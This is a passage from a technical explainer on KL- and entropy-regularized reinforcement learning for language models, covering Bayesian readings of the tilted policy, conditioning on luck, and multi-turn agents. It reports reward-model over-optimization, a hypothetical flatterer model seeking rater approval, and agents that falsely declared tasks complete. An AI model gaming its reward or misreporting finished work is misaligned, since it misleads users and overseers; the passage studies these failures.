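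Zhang and colleagues also prove that inserting extra states into any task with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy optimum as bad as the original task's worst policy, while leaving the highest achievable reward unchanged. They choose the rewards and intervals in the construction for this purpose, so the proof shows how large the gap can be but not how often large gaps occur.

Their experiments, which compared SAC with PPO on six simulated control tasks, suggest that smaller versions occur in practice. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did clearly better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall because it had stopped exploring.

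SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them isn't enough to identify the cause. A modified version of SAC provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate values without the entropy bonus, and used its estimates wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected SAC's mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor.

### Entropy bonuses for language models

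A uniform reference policy is reasonable for a game with ten possible moves but poor for text. Suppose a response has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰ such responses, nearly all of them gibberish. Suppose also that 10¹² of them are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. With α at 0.05, the entropy-regularized optimum produces a correct response less than once in 10²⁹ attempts, and α must fall to about 0.011 before half of its responses are correct. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.05 and a reference policy that is right 30 percent of the time, the optimum is wrong about five times in a billion.

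Training starts from a competent model and stops long before it reaches the entropy-regularized optimum, but the bonus still pushes the policy toward it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model's probability distribution over the first token of its responses before and after training with a plain entropy bonus. Before training, a few meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability. Afterwards, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top.

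*TRE* (2026) argues that even a small probability of nonsense tokens does damage, because one bad token can ruin the rest of the response. If nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 0.1 percent at each step, 63 percent of 1,000-token responses will contain at least one.

In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were. The bonus added little in training on mathematics problems. Shen's alternative, which computes entropy only over the model's more probable tokens and adjusts the coefficient during training, did better than the plain bonus on several mathematics tests. Restricting the entropy to these tokens brings back some of the information that a reference policy would supply, since it uses the model's existing probabilities to determine which tokens are plausible. *Modularized Reinforcement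 Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that their importance depends heavily on context.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared KL and entropy regularization. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted the usual KL penalty from the reward model's score in some runs and added an entropy bonus in others. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

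At the learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, the 1B and 6.9B models with an entropy bonus soon over-optimized, exploiting flaws in the reward model while their summaries got worse. Both trained stably at a tenth of that learning rate. The 1B model also improved on its starting point, but it did about equally well with the entropy coefficient at zero, so its stability didn't come from the bonus. The 2.8B model over-optimized with all six coefficients that Çağatan and Akgün tried, even at a twentieth of the learning rate at which the KL penalty kept it stable.

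Çağatan and Akgün explain this by noting that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy, which pulls it back. The entropy term, −log π(y|x), depends only on how improbable an output is under the current policy, so nothing pulls the policy back when it drifts. Limiting the size of each update much more tightly did not fix the problem in the 2.8B model.

They also reversed the term's sign to penalize entropy. The 1B model then trained stably at the higher learning rate and produced competitive summaries, which suggests that the entropy bonus had contributed to its earlier failure. But no coefficient produced a stable improvement in the 2.8B model, so penalizing entropy is not a general substitute for a reference policy.

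The evidence is limited because each configuration had only one run, on one task with very short outputs. Chance may partly explain the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable. The experiment also tested a modified objective. Longer responses accumulate more entropy, so a plain entropy bonus rewards padding, and Çağatan and Akgün therefore divided the bonus by response length. The optimal policy for this objective is no longer exactly proportional to exp(r/α).

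Leaving out the reference policy works better when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün repeat the derivation of DPO with the entropy-regularized optimum in place of the tilted policy, which removes the reference probabilities from the loss. Adding a correction for length and a required margin between the preferred and rejected responses gives SimPO, a 2024 method that performs well in practice. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin partly replace the reference policy. In RLHF, by contrast, the model's own samples can drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

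## Whether the optimum is a Bayesian posterior

To get a posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the products to sum to 1. The tilted policy has the same form, so Korbak and colleagues treat the reference policy as a prior, exp(reward/β) as a likelihood and the tilted policy as a posterior. On this reading, training with a KL penalty is approximate Bayesian inference, and they doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for it.

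Each hypothesis here is that the text is y, for one possible output y, and not a claim about the world or a setting of the network's weights. The evidence is harder to identify. In the earlier example with four outputs, the supposed likelihoods are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and the last three are too large to be probabilities. The tilted policy is a posterior only if some event has a probability, given each output, that is proportional to these numbers.

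### The optimality variable

The usual solution is to invent the event. Levine attaches to every step of a task a variable O that is either 1, for "optimal", or 0, and sets the probability of 1 to the exponential of the reward. Levine grants that this choice may look arbitrary at first and justifies it by the posterior that it produces. Korbak and colleagues use a single such variable for a whole text. With β included, and with r_max for the highest possible reward, the definition is

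P(O = 1 | y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β )

Subtracting r_max keeps the probability at or below 1. Korbak and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that rewards are never positive. The subtraction doesn't affect the posterior, because it multiplies every likelihood by the same factor, which cancels when the posterior is normalized. Conditioning the reference policy on O = 1 therefore gives exactly the tilted policy.

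One can sample from the posterior by drawing a text y from the reference policy and keeping it with probability P(O = 1 | y). In the four-output example with β at 1, this procedure keeps every D, 37 percent of the Cs, 14 percent of the Bs and 5 percent of the As, or about 11 percent of all texts. Of the texts kept, 26 percent are A, 36 percent are B, 29 percent are C and 9 percent are D, the same proportions as under the tilted policy.

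The name "optimality" is misleading, because O = 1 means only that a text survived a random selection that favours high rewards. B is the most common text among the survivors, even though its reward is 2 below the maximum.

The coin works only if the reward has an upper limit, because conditioning on an event of probability P can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/P. If rewards have no upper limit, the tilt multiplies some outputs' probabilities by arbitrarily large factors, which conditioning on an event with positive probability can't do. In the earlier example, where the reward equals the number of tokens, there is a tilted policy at a β of 2 but no optimality variable. In practice, caps on output length remove the problem.

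For any bounded reward, then, the tilted policy is formally a posterior. This is a weak result, because we choose the optimality variable's probabilities to fit the reward. The same construction works even for a reward assigned to texts at random, which wouldn't be evidence about anything.

### Training as variational inference

When a posterior is too hard to compute, statisticians often choose a family of manageable distributions and look for the member with the smallest reverse KL to the posterior. This is variational inference. Korbak and colleagues show that it leads to the KL-regularized objective. Start from the probability that a text from the reference policy has O = 1, and multiply and divide by the probabilities of an arbitrary policy π:

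log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [ π_ref(y) P(O = 1 | y) / π(y) ]

The sum is an average under π. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log P(O = 1) ≥ E_π[ log P(O = 1 | y) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Substituting the definition of O turns it into (J(π) − r_max)/β, where J is the KL-regularized objective, so raising J raises the bound. The identity in the derivation of the tilted policy implies that the gap between log P(O = 1) and the bound is KL(π‖π*). In the four-output example, log P(O = 1) is −2.18. The bound is −2.49 for the reference policy, −4.61 for the policy that always produces D, and exactly log P(O = 1) for the tilted policy.

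Korbak and colleagues argue that this derivation explains the KL penalty, which otherwise looks like an ad hoc correction to the reward. The penalty appears because the aim is to match a posterior, which includes the prior. But the derivation assumes that the developer wants the posterior. A developer who wants the highest-scoring text has no reason to start from log P(O = 1).

The Bayesian view also separates two tasks, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, for example by exponentiating the reward. If a chatbot must never swear, a developer could instead assign probability zero to every text that contains a curse word and rescale the rest. Inference means sampling from the target, or from something close to it. A developer can do this by training with a KL penalty or by filtering, which leaves the model unchanged and discards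 unacceptable samples.

Fan describes another method of inference, which is to sample from the reference policy, weight each text by exp(reward/β) and train a model to imitate the weighted texts. This minimizes the forward KL from the tilted policy to the model, whereas KL-regularized reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL. Both have the same optimum if the model can represent the tilted policy, but otherwise their best approximations to it can differ.

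Separating the target distribution from the algorithm that approximates it helps to diagnose failures. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the penalized runs that collapsed onto a few sentences were failures of inference, since the target distribution was far more varied. When a policy produces bad answers because the reward model scores them highly, the target is wrong, and a better algorithm would only bring the policy closer to it. A developer can sometimes detect a wrong target before training by sampling from it with a filter and reading the results.

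Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain an empirical pattern. In RLHF experiments from 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The formula partly explains this. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tilted policy with divergence K gains exactly σ√(2K) in expected reward. The formula does not establish that the policies reached during training are tilted policies.

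### Updating without a likelihood

In 2016, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker justified the exponential without conditioning on an event. In their generalized form of Bayesian updating, a loss function replaces the likelihood, and the new belief minimizes expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. The solution is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). Setting the loss to −reward/β gives the tilted policy, which Fan therefore calls a Gibbs posterior with a pseudo-likelihood.

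Bissiri, Holmes and Walker defend this rule by requiring coherence, meaning that updating on two pieces of data in turn must give the same result as updating on both at once. The exponential satisfies this requirement because exp(a) times exp(b) is exp(a + b). For language models, training to the optimum on one reward, then using the result as the reference policy for training on a second reward, has the same optimum as training once on their sum. Training twice on the same reward therefore doubles the update, as though the second run had brought new evidence.

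Unlike an ordinary likelihood, a loss has no natural scale. If a test detects a disease in 90 percent of the people who have it and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of those who don't, a positive result should multiply the odds that the patient has the disease by nine. A reward of 0.9 does not by itself determine how far a policy should move. The developer must also choose β, and generalized Bayesian updating does not by itself determine the right value.

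### A lucky batch

The Gibbs conditioning principle, a result from probability theory and statistical physics, provides an event to condition on without adding an artificial binary variable. Suppose someone draws a large batch of independent responses from the reference policy, and their average reward happens to be c, well above the policy's expected reward. As the batch grows, the distribution of a response picked from it at random approaches the tilted policy whose expected reward is c.

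In the four-output example, about one in 320 batches of ten samples has an average reward of exactly 1.2. A random member of such a batch is A, B, C or D with probability 25, 37, 30 and 8 percent. Even with batches this small, these probabilities are close to those of the tilted policy with β = 1, which are 26, 36, 29 and 9 percent and give an expected reward of 1.20. The reason is that, of the many mixtures of outputs with a given average reward, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy is by far the most likely in a large batch. This mixture is the I-projection from the earlier section.

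The event concerns the whole batch, not a single response. If we instead required one response to have a reward of at least 1.2, only C and D could occur, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. The tilted policy still produces A about a quarter of the time because a batch with a good average can contain poor responses. On this reading, the average reward c also determines β, so β is no longer a free choice. The tilted policy describes the reference policy's responses given that a large batch of them has an unusually high average reward. This is a real conditional probability, but an odd way to describe what a user wants from one answer.

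### When the update is literally Bayesian

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, sets a stricter standard. The updated policy must be the posterior within a single fixed joint distribution over outputs and evidence, so that the evidence z is a genuine variable that carries information about the output. For a single response to a single prompt, Ortega's condition reduces to

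r(y) = β · i(y; z) + constant

where i(y; z) = log( P(y|z) / P(y) ) is the pointwise mutual information between the output and the evidence. It measures how much more probable the output becomes once we learn z. By Bayes' rule it also equals log( P(z|y) / P(z) ), so the reward must be β times the log-probability of the evidence given the output, up to a constant.

For any bounded reward, the optimum is a Bayesian posterior if the evidence is O = 1, where O is the optimality variable. But if the joint distribution comes first, the reward has to fit it. For example, the observation "a reader found this text inoffensive" already has some probability for each text, and at a given β only one reward, up to an additive constant, matches those probabilities.

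Suppose the reference policy produces only two responses, each half the time. A randomly chosen reader finds the first inoffensive with probability 90 percent and the second with probability 30 percent. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, similar to an example from Korbak and colleagues, and β is 1, the optimal policy produces the first response 75 percent of the time. This is also the posterior probability that a response is the first one, given that a reader found it inoffensive, so the optimal policy in this example is a Bayesian posterior.

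With the same reward and a β of 0.5, the probability of the first response rises to 90 percent, which is its posterior probability after two independent readers have both found the text inoffensive. At a β of 0.05, the tilted policy is the posterior after twenty such verdicts, and the second response has almost no probability. If a developer has consulted only one reader, a β below 1 counts that reader's verdict more than once. At a β of 2, the verdict gets half weight, and the first response has a probability of 63 percent.

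In the preference model behind RLHF, the difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. With β at 1, the tilted policy therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by its odds of being preferred to a fixed comparison text, then normalizes. Bayes' rule multiplies by the probability of being preferred instead, so the tilted policy is not the posterior given that preference. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and people prefer the first to the comparison text 90 percent of the time and the second 50 percent of the time. The first response's score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2, so the tilted policy produces it 90 percent of the time. Its posterior probability, given only that a person preferred the response to the comparison text, is 64 percent.

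An ordinary RLHF score can also have an approximate Bayesian reading if the observed event is a choice from a longer list. If the same preference model extends to such choices, and a person picks the response from a list that also contains a hundred texts as good as the comparison text, the posterior is 89 percent. That choice is much stronger evidence than the single comparisons that people actually made.

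Ortega's standard also links the rewards for different pieces of evidence. In the example with readers, the verdict "inoffensive" has a 60 percent probability and raises the probability of the first response from 50 to 75 percent. The verdict "offensive" has a 40 percent probability and must lower it from 50 to 12.5 percent, because the two posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the verdicts, must average to the prior. A developer who chose the rewards for the two verdicts separately could easily break this rule, for instance by making the first response more probable after both verdicts.

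Mutual information is also symmetric, since the evidence raises the probability of the output by the same factor as the output raises the probability of the evidence. Ortega shows that if values depend only on what is known, not on the order in which it was learned, then the rewards for updating in one direction constrain the rewards for updating in the other. A reward that meets the standard therefore cannot express arbitrary preferences. Ortega contrasts this with the usual treatment in economics, where preferences are independent of beliefs.

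In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) hope to use language models safely as predictors by conditioning them on carefully chosen observations. This would be easier if RLHF also produced a conditional of the original model. They discuss when it does in *Interactions with other approaches*, a post based on one part of the paper. They suggest having people estimate the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Where that is impossible, they recommend at least bounding the reward, which limits the size of the update.

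According to Hubinger and colleagues, giving a model that predicts camera images a reward of 1 if a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise corresponds to conditioning on a cat. The correspondence is inexact when β is positive. The optimal policy is then the posterior given that an alarm has sounded, where the alarm always sounds if there is a cat and sounds with probability exp(−1/β) if there isn't. When β is 1, this false-alarm rate is 37 percent.

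Their second reward is how beautiful people find the image. A model trained on it might learn to predict a more beautiful world, the taste of this particular rater, or a flatterer who wants the rater's approval. On the training prompts, the reward and the reference policy completely determine the tilted policy, however we describe it. The three descriptions make different predictions on new prompts, where the formula applies only if someone specifies the reward there too. This problem is separate from Ortega's, because a reward could meet Ortega's condition on every training prompt without determining which of the three the network has learned.

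### Reward maximization or divergence minimization

Korbak and colleagues also argue that the Bayesian reading explains why KL-regularized training succeeds. They call their argument a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for evidence that two abilities are separate because each can be lost without the other. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty leads to degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control, proposed by Khalifa and colleagues, minimizes the forward KL from a target distribution to the policy. It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized training. Korbak and colleagues infer that the success comes from minimizing a divergence rather than from maximizing reward.

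Generative Distributional Control doesn't use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but its target still favours the texts that the developer prefers, so the second half of the argument removes less than it appears to. Without that preference, minimizing the divergence would return the original model. The comparison therefore shows that there are several ways to approach a good target. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, imitating reward-weighted samples worked about as well as standard baselines, which supports the same conclusion.

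In KL-regularized training, we cannot separate the two explanations, because raising the penalized reward is the same as reducing the divergence from the tilted policy. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs, so minimizing the divergence from it leads to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues want to avoid. The shape of the tilted policy matters more than whether we describe training as maximizing reward or minimizing divergence.

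The evidence for the first half is mixed. In the summarization experiments of Çağatan and Akgün, models often over-optimized when an entropy bonus replaced the KL penalty. But Lambert's lecture for the RLHF Book, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, shows a healthy run with β at zero, in which OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, was trained with verifiable rewards for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference policy rose and then fluctuated. The curves don't show how varied the outputs were, so some diversity may have been lost, but training without the penalty does not always produce degenerate text.

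Çağatan and Akgün's experiment used a learned reward model, while the OLMo run used a checker. Perhaps the penalty matters most when the reward is unreliable.

Defenders of the Bayesian reading can reply that a run with β at zero may still have an implicit penalty. Many algorithms limit the size of each update, and developers stop training after a finite time, so the policy stays fairly close to its starting point. Korbak argued this on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety research, saying that such methods still amount to updating a prior. Hubinger and colleagues agree that implicit limits may work about as well as explicit ones, but do not believe the formal convergence result holds for implicit limits. If every method that limits how far a model moves counts as inference, the claim that inference explains the success becomes hard to test.

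### Whether closeness has value of its own

Korbak's reply came in a discussion of a post summarizing the paper. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, agreed with much of the paper and valued its distinction between modelling and inference, but rejected its view of collapse. He wrote that in practice, training should often aim for a policy with zero entropy, because the best action is not random and a model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. He thought the reward should include variety if variety matters, and staying close to web text seemed to him more of a hack than a principle.

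His point about variety needs some care, because a policy that always produces one best output is optimal under any reward for single outputs. To favor variety, the reward has to apply to a set of outputs, or to each attempt in light of earlier ones. Suppose one answer to a problem is right with probability 60 percent and a second answer is right otherwise. A model that makes two independent attempts succeeds 60 percent of the time if it always gives the likelier answer, and 76 percent of the time if it gives that answer in 60 percent of its attempts and the other answer in the rest. A model that remembers its first attempt can try the two answers in turn and always succeed, without any randomness.

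Here a reward for solving the problem within two attempts produces the right amount of variety without requiring closeness to web text. Robert Kirk, then a PhD student at University College London, took a similar view. He distinguished collapse onto a bad output from collapse onto the best one, asked why the second was a problem, and called the KL term an "optimisation hack".

Another participant disagreed with Christiano, arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth, and that a policy that maximizes flawed feedback will exploit the flaws. Staying close to existing data limits this exploitation. The participant added that there is also a principled reason to stay close if the goal is to predict the world, since the feedback then only selects one of the predictor's conditional distributions. Christiano's own reasons for a penalty were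 practical. It keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's changes so that the reward model can keep up.

Korbak put the argument from feedback in Bayesian terms. Web text contains human knowledge, reasoning and values, and may already roughly match what people want. The reward then only has to adjust this starting point, and the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text. He suggested that a good Bayesian should keep some prior rather than trust the reward model blindly.

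This argument uses "prior" in two senses. The reference policy is a prior over which text appears, but someone who distrusts a reward model needs a prior over which texts are good. They would combine that prior with the reward model's scores to estimate how good each text is, and could then choose the single text with the highest estimate. The reference policy can stand in for such a prior only to the extent that common texts tend to be better than rare ones. That is plausible for gibberish, which is rare and bad, but much less plausible for a correct proof that few people could write.

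The protection against a flawed reward also depends on β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilt can't multiply the probability of any output by more than exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and almost 500 million when β is 0.05. The smaller β therefore offers far less protection, even though the optimum has the form of a posterior at both values.

Korbak eventually attributed much of the disagreement to differences in what people want a language model to be. He conceded that closeness to the original distribution may be useful only as a means to better training for a system that makes decisions, while closeness to human text may be valuable in itself for a conversational system that serves as a source of knowledge and common sense. Kirk expected the future systems that matter for safety to be decision-makers that take many steps in an environment. He also asked whether the analysis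 would still hold if a model queried a search engine or talked to a person during training. The policy would then determine only part of the text, and the penalty would not control the replies the model receives.

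## Conditioning on reward when outcomes depend on chance

Kirk's question about search engines and conversations points to a limit of the Bayesian reading. When a model writes a single reply, it chooses every token, so conditioning on a high reward changes only the model's own choices. When a search engine or a user supplies some of the text, the probability of the whole exchange has factors of two kinds:

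P(history) = π_ref(a₁|s₁) · P(o₁|s₁, a₁) · π_ref(a₂|s₂) · P(o₂|s₂, a₂) · …

Here a is what the model writes, o is what the environment returns, and s is everything that came before. Training can change the model's factors but not the environment's. Conditioning on a high reward changes both, so the resulting distribution describes a model that acts well and also gets favorable outcomes by chance.

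### The lottery ticket

Suppose the reference policy chooses each of two actions, A and B, half the time, and β is 1. Action A always has a reward of 1. Action B has a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

| History | Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 0.30 |
| B wins | 4 | 0.05 | 54.60 | 0.60 |
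| B loses | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Conditioning weights A by 2.72 and B by the average of exp(reward) over its two outcomes, which is 6.36, so the resulting policy chooses B 70 percent of the time. The ticket wins 86 percent of the time in the conditioned histories, but a real ticket still wins only 10 percent of the time. The policy's actual expected reward is therefore 0.58, lower than the 0.70 of the untrained reference policy.

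The KL-regularized objective contains the expected reward, so computing the optimal policy means averaging each action's reward over the chance outcomes before exponentiating. The expected reward of B is 0.4, so the weights are exp(1) = 2.72 for A and exp(0.4) = 1.49 for B. The optimal policy chooses A 65 percent of the time and has an expected reward of 0.79.

The two policies differ more as β shrinks. At β = 0.05, the conditioned policy chooses B almost every time, while the optimal policy chooses B about six times in a million. When β is above about 2, both choose A more often than B.

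Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this problem in methods such as Decision Transformer, which train a network to predict the action that preceded a given total reward and then condition it on a high one. In one of their tasks, the training data contain three actions equally often. One always gives a reward of 1, and a second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When conditioned on a reward of 1, the network chooses the second action a third of the time, for an expected reward of −0.17. More data would not help, because the network correctly predicts that the second action preceded a third of the rewards of 1.

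Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of conditioning reliably achieves a goal only if the goal is independent of how the environment's chance events turned out. Their method sorts histories into groups that are independent of those outcomes and conditions on each group's average reward. In Connect Four, against an opponent that moves partly at random, the method scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for conditioning on the reward itself. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

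### Holding the environment fixed

Levine shows how the same error enters tasks with many steps. Conditioning every step on the optimality variable gives, with β included,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[ exp( V(s′)/β ) ]

whereas the soft Bellman equation has the plain average E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. With the exponential average, one excellent outcome can outweigh many likely bad ones. Levine's diagnosis is that conditioning treats the environment as something the agent can also influence, at a price for departing from its true probabilities. The lottery ticket has a value of log 6.36, or 1.85, under conditioning. That is the expected reward of a ticket that wins 86 percent of the time, 3.43, minus the KL divergence between those odds and the real ones, 1.58.

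Levine corrects this by using variational inference with a restricted family of distributions over histories. Each distribution in the family can have its own policy but must use the environment's true probabilities. Those probabilities appear in both the approximating distribution and the unnormalized posterior, so they cancel in the logarithm of the ratio. The objective is then the expected reward minus the KL penalty at each step, with outcomes following their true probabilities. Maximizing it backwards from the last step gives the soft Bellman equations again, and the policy no longer favors the ticket.

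After the repair, the optimum is the policy whose histories in the real environment come closest to the posterior in reverse KL, rather than the posterior itself. In the lottery example, a gap of 0.77 nats remains even for the best policy, because no policy can make the ticket win more often. When every action has a deterministic result, the gap disappears and the optimum is exactly the posterior. Levine concedes that holding the environment fixed by hand is a somewhat unsatisfying departure from the original framework, which only requires writing down a model and conditioning on the evidence.

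On the forum, Korbak answered Kirk by treating an interactive policy as a collection of separate distributions, one for each situation. Each would probably collapse onto a single best action if trained on reward alone, which he thought was arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning. The optimal KL-regularized policy still has the tilted form in each situation, π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) up to normalization. One could define an optimality variable with a likelihood proportional to exp(Q/β), but Q is an average over everything that might follow, including the policy's own later choices. Computing the likelihood would therefore require solving the control problem that inference was supposed to solve.

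### Chance and ignorance

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a different objection, which applies when the agent doesn't yet know how its environment works, unlike in a lottery with known odds. It argues that the inference framework in Levine's tutorial ignores this uncertainty, so the framework's "posterior" over actions bears little relation to the probability that an action is best.

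In a version of their example with 100 actions, the first action gives a reward of 1 and another 98 give 0.999. The last action is the unknown one, and it gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. Over many rounds, the agent should try the unknown action once, because a bad result loses 3 compared with the first action, while a good result gains 1 in every later round. But the unknown action's average reward is 0, so a maximum-entropy policy based on average rewards rarely tries it. The policy chooses it about once in 270 rounds with an entropy coefficient of 1, and about once in two million with a coefficient of 0.1.

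O'Donoghue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, has a regret of 2. The best setting for soft Q-learning, the maximum-entropy method, amounts to choosing at random, and even then its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

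They also propose a fix, K-learning, which averages the exponentiated value of an action over the agent's beliefs about that value. At a coefficient of 1, the unknown action gets a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76, more than the safe action's 2.72. The same exponential average made the lottery ticket attractive. This optimism helps here because the agent learns the unknown action's reward by trying it once, but it is harmful in the lottery, where the next ticket is just as random however many the agent has tried.

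Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, replace the invented optimality variable with the event that the optimal policy for the true environment reaches a given state and takes a given action. Their example is a chain of states where each step gives a tiny negative reward, leaving gives zero, and reaching the end gives either 1 or −1. The two values are equally likely, but the value is the same on every attempt. Soft Q-learning continues with probability one half at each state, so it needs about half a million attempts on average to reach the end of a 20-state chain. A policy based on the true posterior probability of optimality needs two on average. That posterior is usually too hard to compute, but their approximation, VAPOR, reaches the end of this chain on the first attempt.

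Defenders of the older framework can reply that it was meant for finding a good policy in a given environment, and that its algorithms often work. O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that these algorithms can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. The tilted policy also remains the optimum for a single text reply, despite the objection. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that the environment's behaviour is known in ordinary language-model training, because each new state is the old text with a token added. The optimum stays the same even if uncertainty about which replies earn high rewards prevents training from finding it.

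### Tools and conversations

For models that use tools or talk with people, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derive the KL-regularized optimum over several rounds. It has the form that Levine's repair gives, with the average over the environment's replies inside Q. Solving for the reward of a single history then gives

r = β Σ log( π*(a_h|s_h)/π_ref(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s₁) + Σ [ V(s_{h+1}) − E V(s_{h+1}) ]

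The last sum is the luck term, which adds up how much better the environment's reply was than the average reply at each round. For a winning lottery ticket, the three terms are −0.34, 0.74 and 3.60, which add up to the reward of 4. The inversion behind DPO is this same equation without the luck term. When the luck term is present, the policy's log-ratios no longer determine the reward of a particular history.

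The luck term is usually zero when the tool is a code interpreter, because the same program gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues therefore apply a multi-round version of DPO to mathematics problems and leave the interpreter's output out of the loss. The accuracy of one model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, rose from 77.5 to 83.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 percent on the harder MATH set. They warn that the same loss is biased for conversations, where the other party's replies are random.

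The size of this bias depends on the stakes. If a policy were trained with DPO on many comparisons between A and a lottery ticket, labeled according to the usual preference model, it would choose A 66 percent of the time, close to the correct 65. If the prize were 100 instead of 4, the ticket's expected reward would be 10 and the optimal policy would almost always buy it. DPO would still choose A 66 percent of the time, because each winning ticket affects the result of only one comparison, however large the prize is. So DPO can undervalue a gamble that conditioning on high reward would overvalue.

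Recent methods for training agents mostly hold the environment fixed. *A²TGPO* (2026) excludes tool-produced tokens from the loss, so training does not directly make a search engine's results more likely. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, penalizing the KL divergence at each step is equivalent to penalizing it over whole histories, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing websites, uses the same soft Bellman recursion in its theory.

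Other work removes the randomness. *DRIFT* (2026) trains models to correct their answers over several turns, but its simulated user always responds to a wrong answer with a fixed message asking for another try, so the exact Bayesian reading still holds. Real users are less predictable. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore learns a Q-function that predicts how a conversation will turn out after a given response, and uses that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. This correctly averages over users' possible replies before taking the exponential. However, the Q-function predicts outcomes with the current policy writing the later responses, so a single round of training improves the policy but may not reach the multi-turn optimum.

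### Acting on information the model lacks

Conditioning on success can also make a model act as though it had information it lacks. Suppose a user wants a document in one of two formats, each equally likely. A correct guess has a reward of 1 and a wrong guess 0. Asking first always leads to the right format, but the delay lowers the reward to 0.9. The reference policy asks half the time, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy asks 98 percent of the time, but conditioning gives a policy that asks only 42 percent of the time, because nearly all the guesses in the conditioned histories are right.

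In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure in real agents. They studied a method that gives a copy of the model extra information, such as a reference solution or hindsight about failed attempts, and trains the original model to match the copy's token probabilities. The trained agents picked up the copy's confident manner without its knowledge. In one task, an agent queried the wrong data, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that it had never assigned. In the worst case, a model performed worse after this training than before it.

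Their alternative keeps the extra information in the prompt for hard tasks during training and reinforces attempts according to their reward. On two benchmarks of app use and software repair, it improved average scores by 7 to 58 percent over GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Like conditioning on reward, the method that failed has a target that depends on facts the policy can't observe when it acts.

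### Noisy graders

Chance can also enter through the grader. Suppose it makes a fresh random error 10 percent of the time, passing wrong answers and failing right ones, and the reference policy is right half the time. Keeping only the answers that pass gives a policy that is right 90 percent of the time. With β at 0.05, the KL-regularized optimum is wrong only about once in nine million attempts, because right answers have an expected reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. Taking the expected reward helps only with errors that average out. If the grader always passes the same wrong answer, the reward itself is flawed, and averaging doesn't correct it.

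An algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward should therefore tolerate random grading errors, although they make its updates noisier. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates the effect for a single choice between two actions, with eight attempts per update and a 10 percent chance that noise corrupts an outcome. The average update was the same size whether noise affected the attempts independently or all eight together, but the variance of the updates was more than twice as large when it affected them together.

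## The KL coefficient: from imitation to reward maximization

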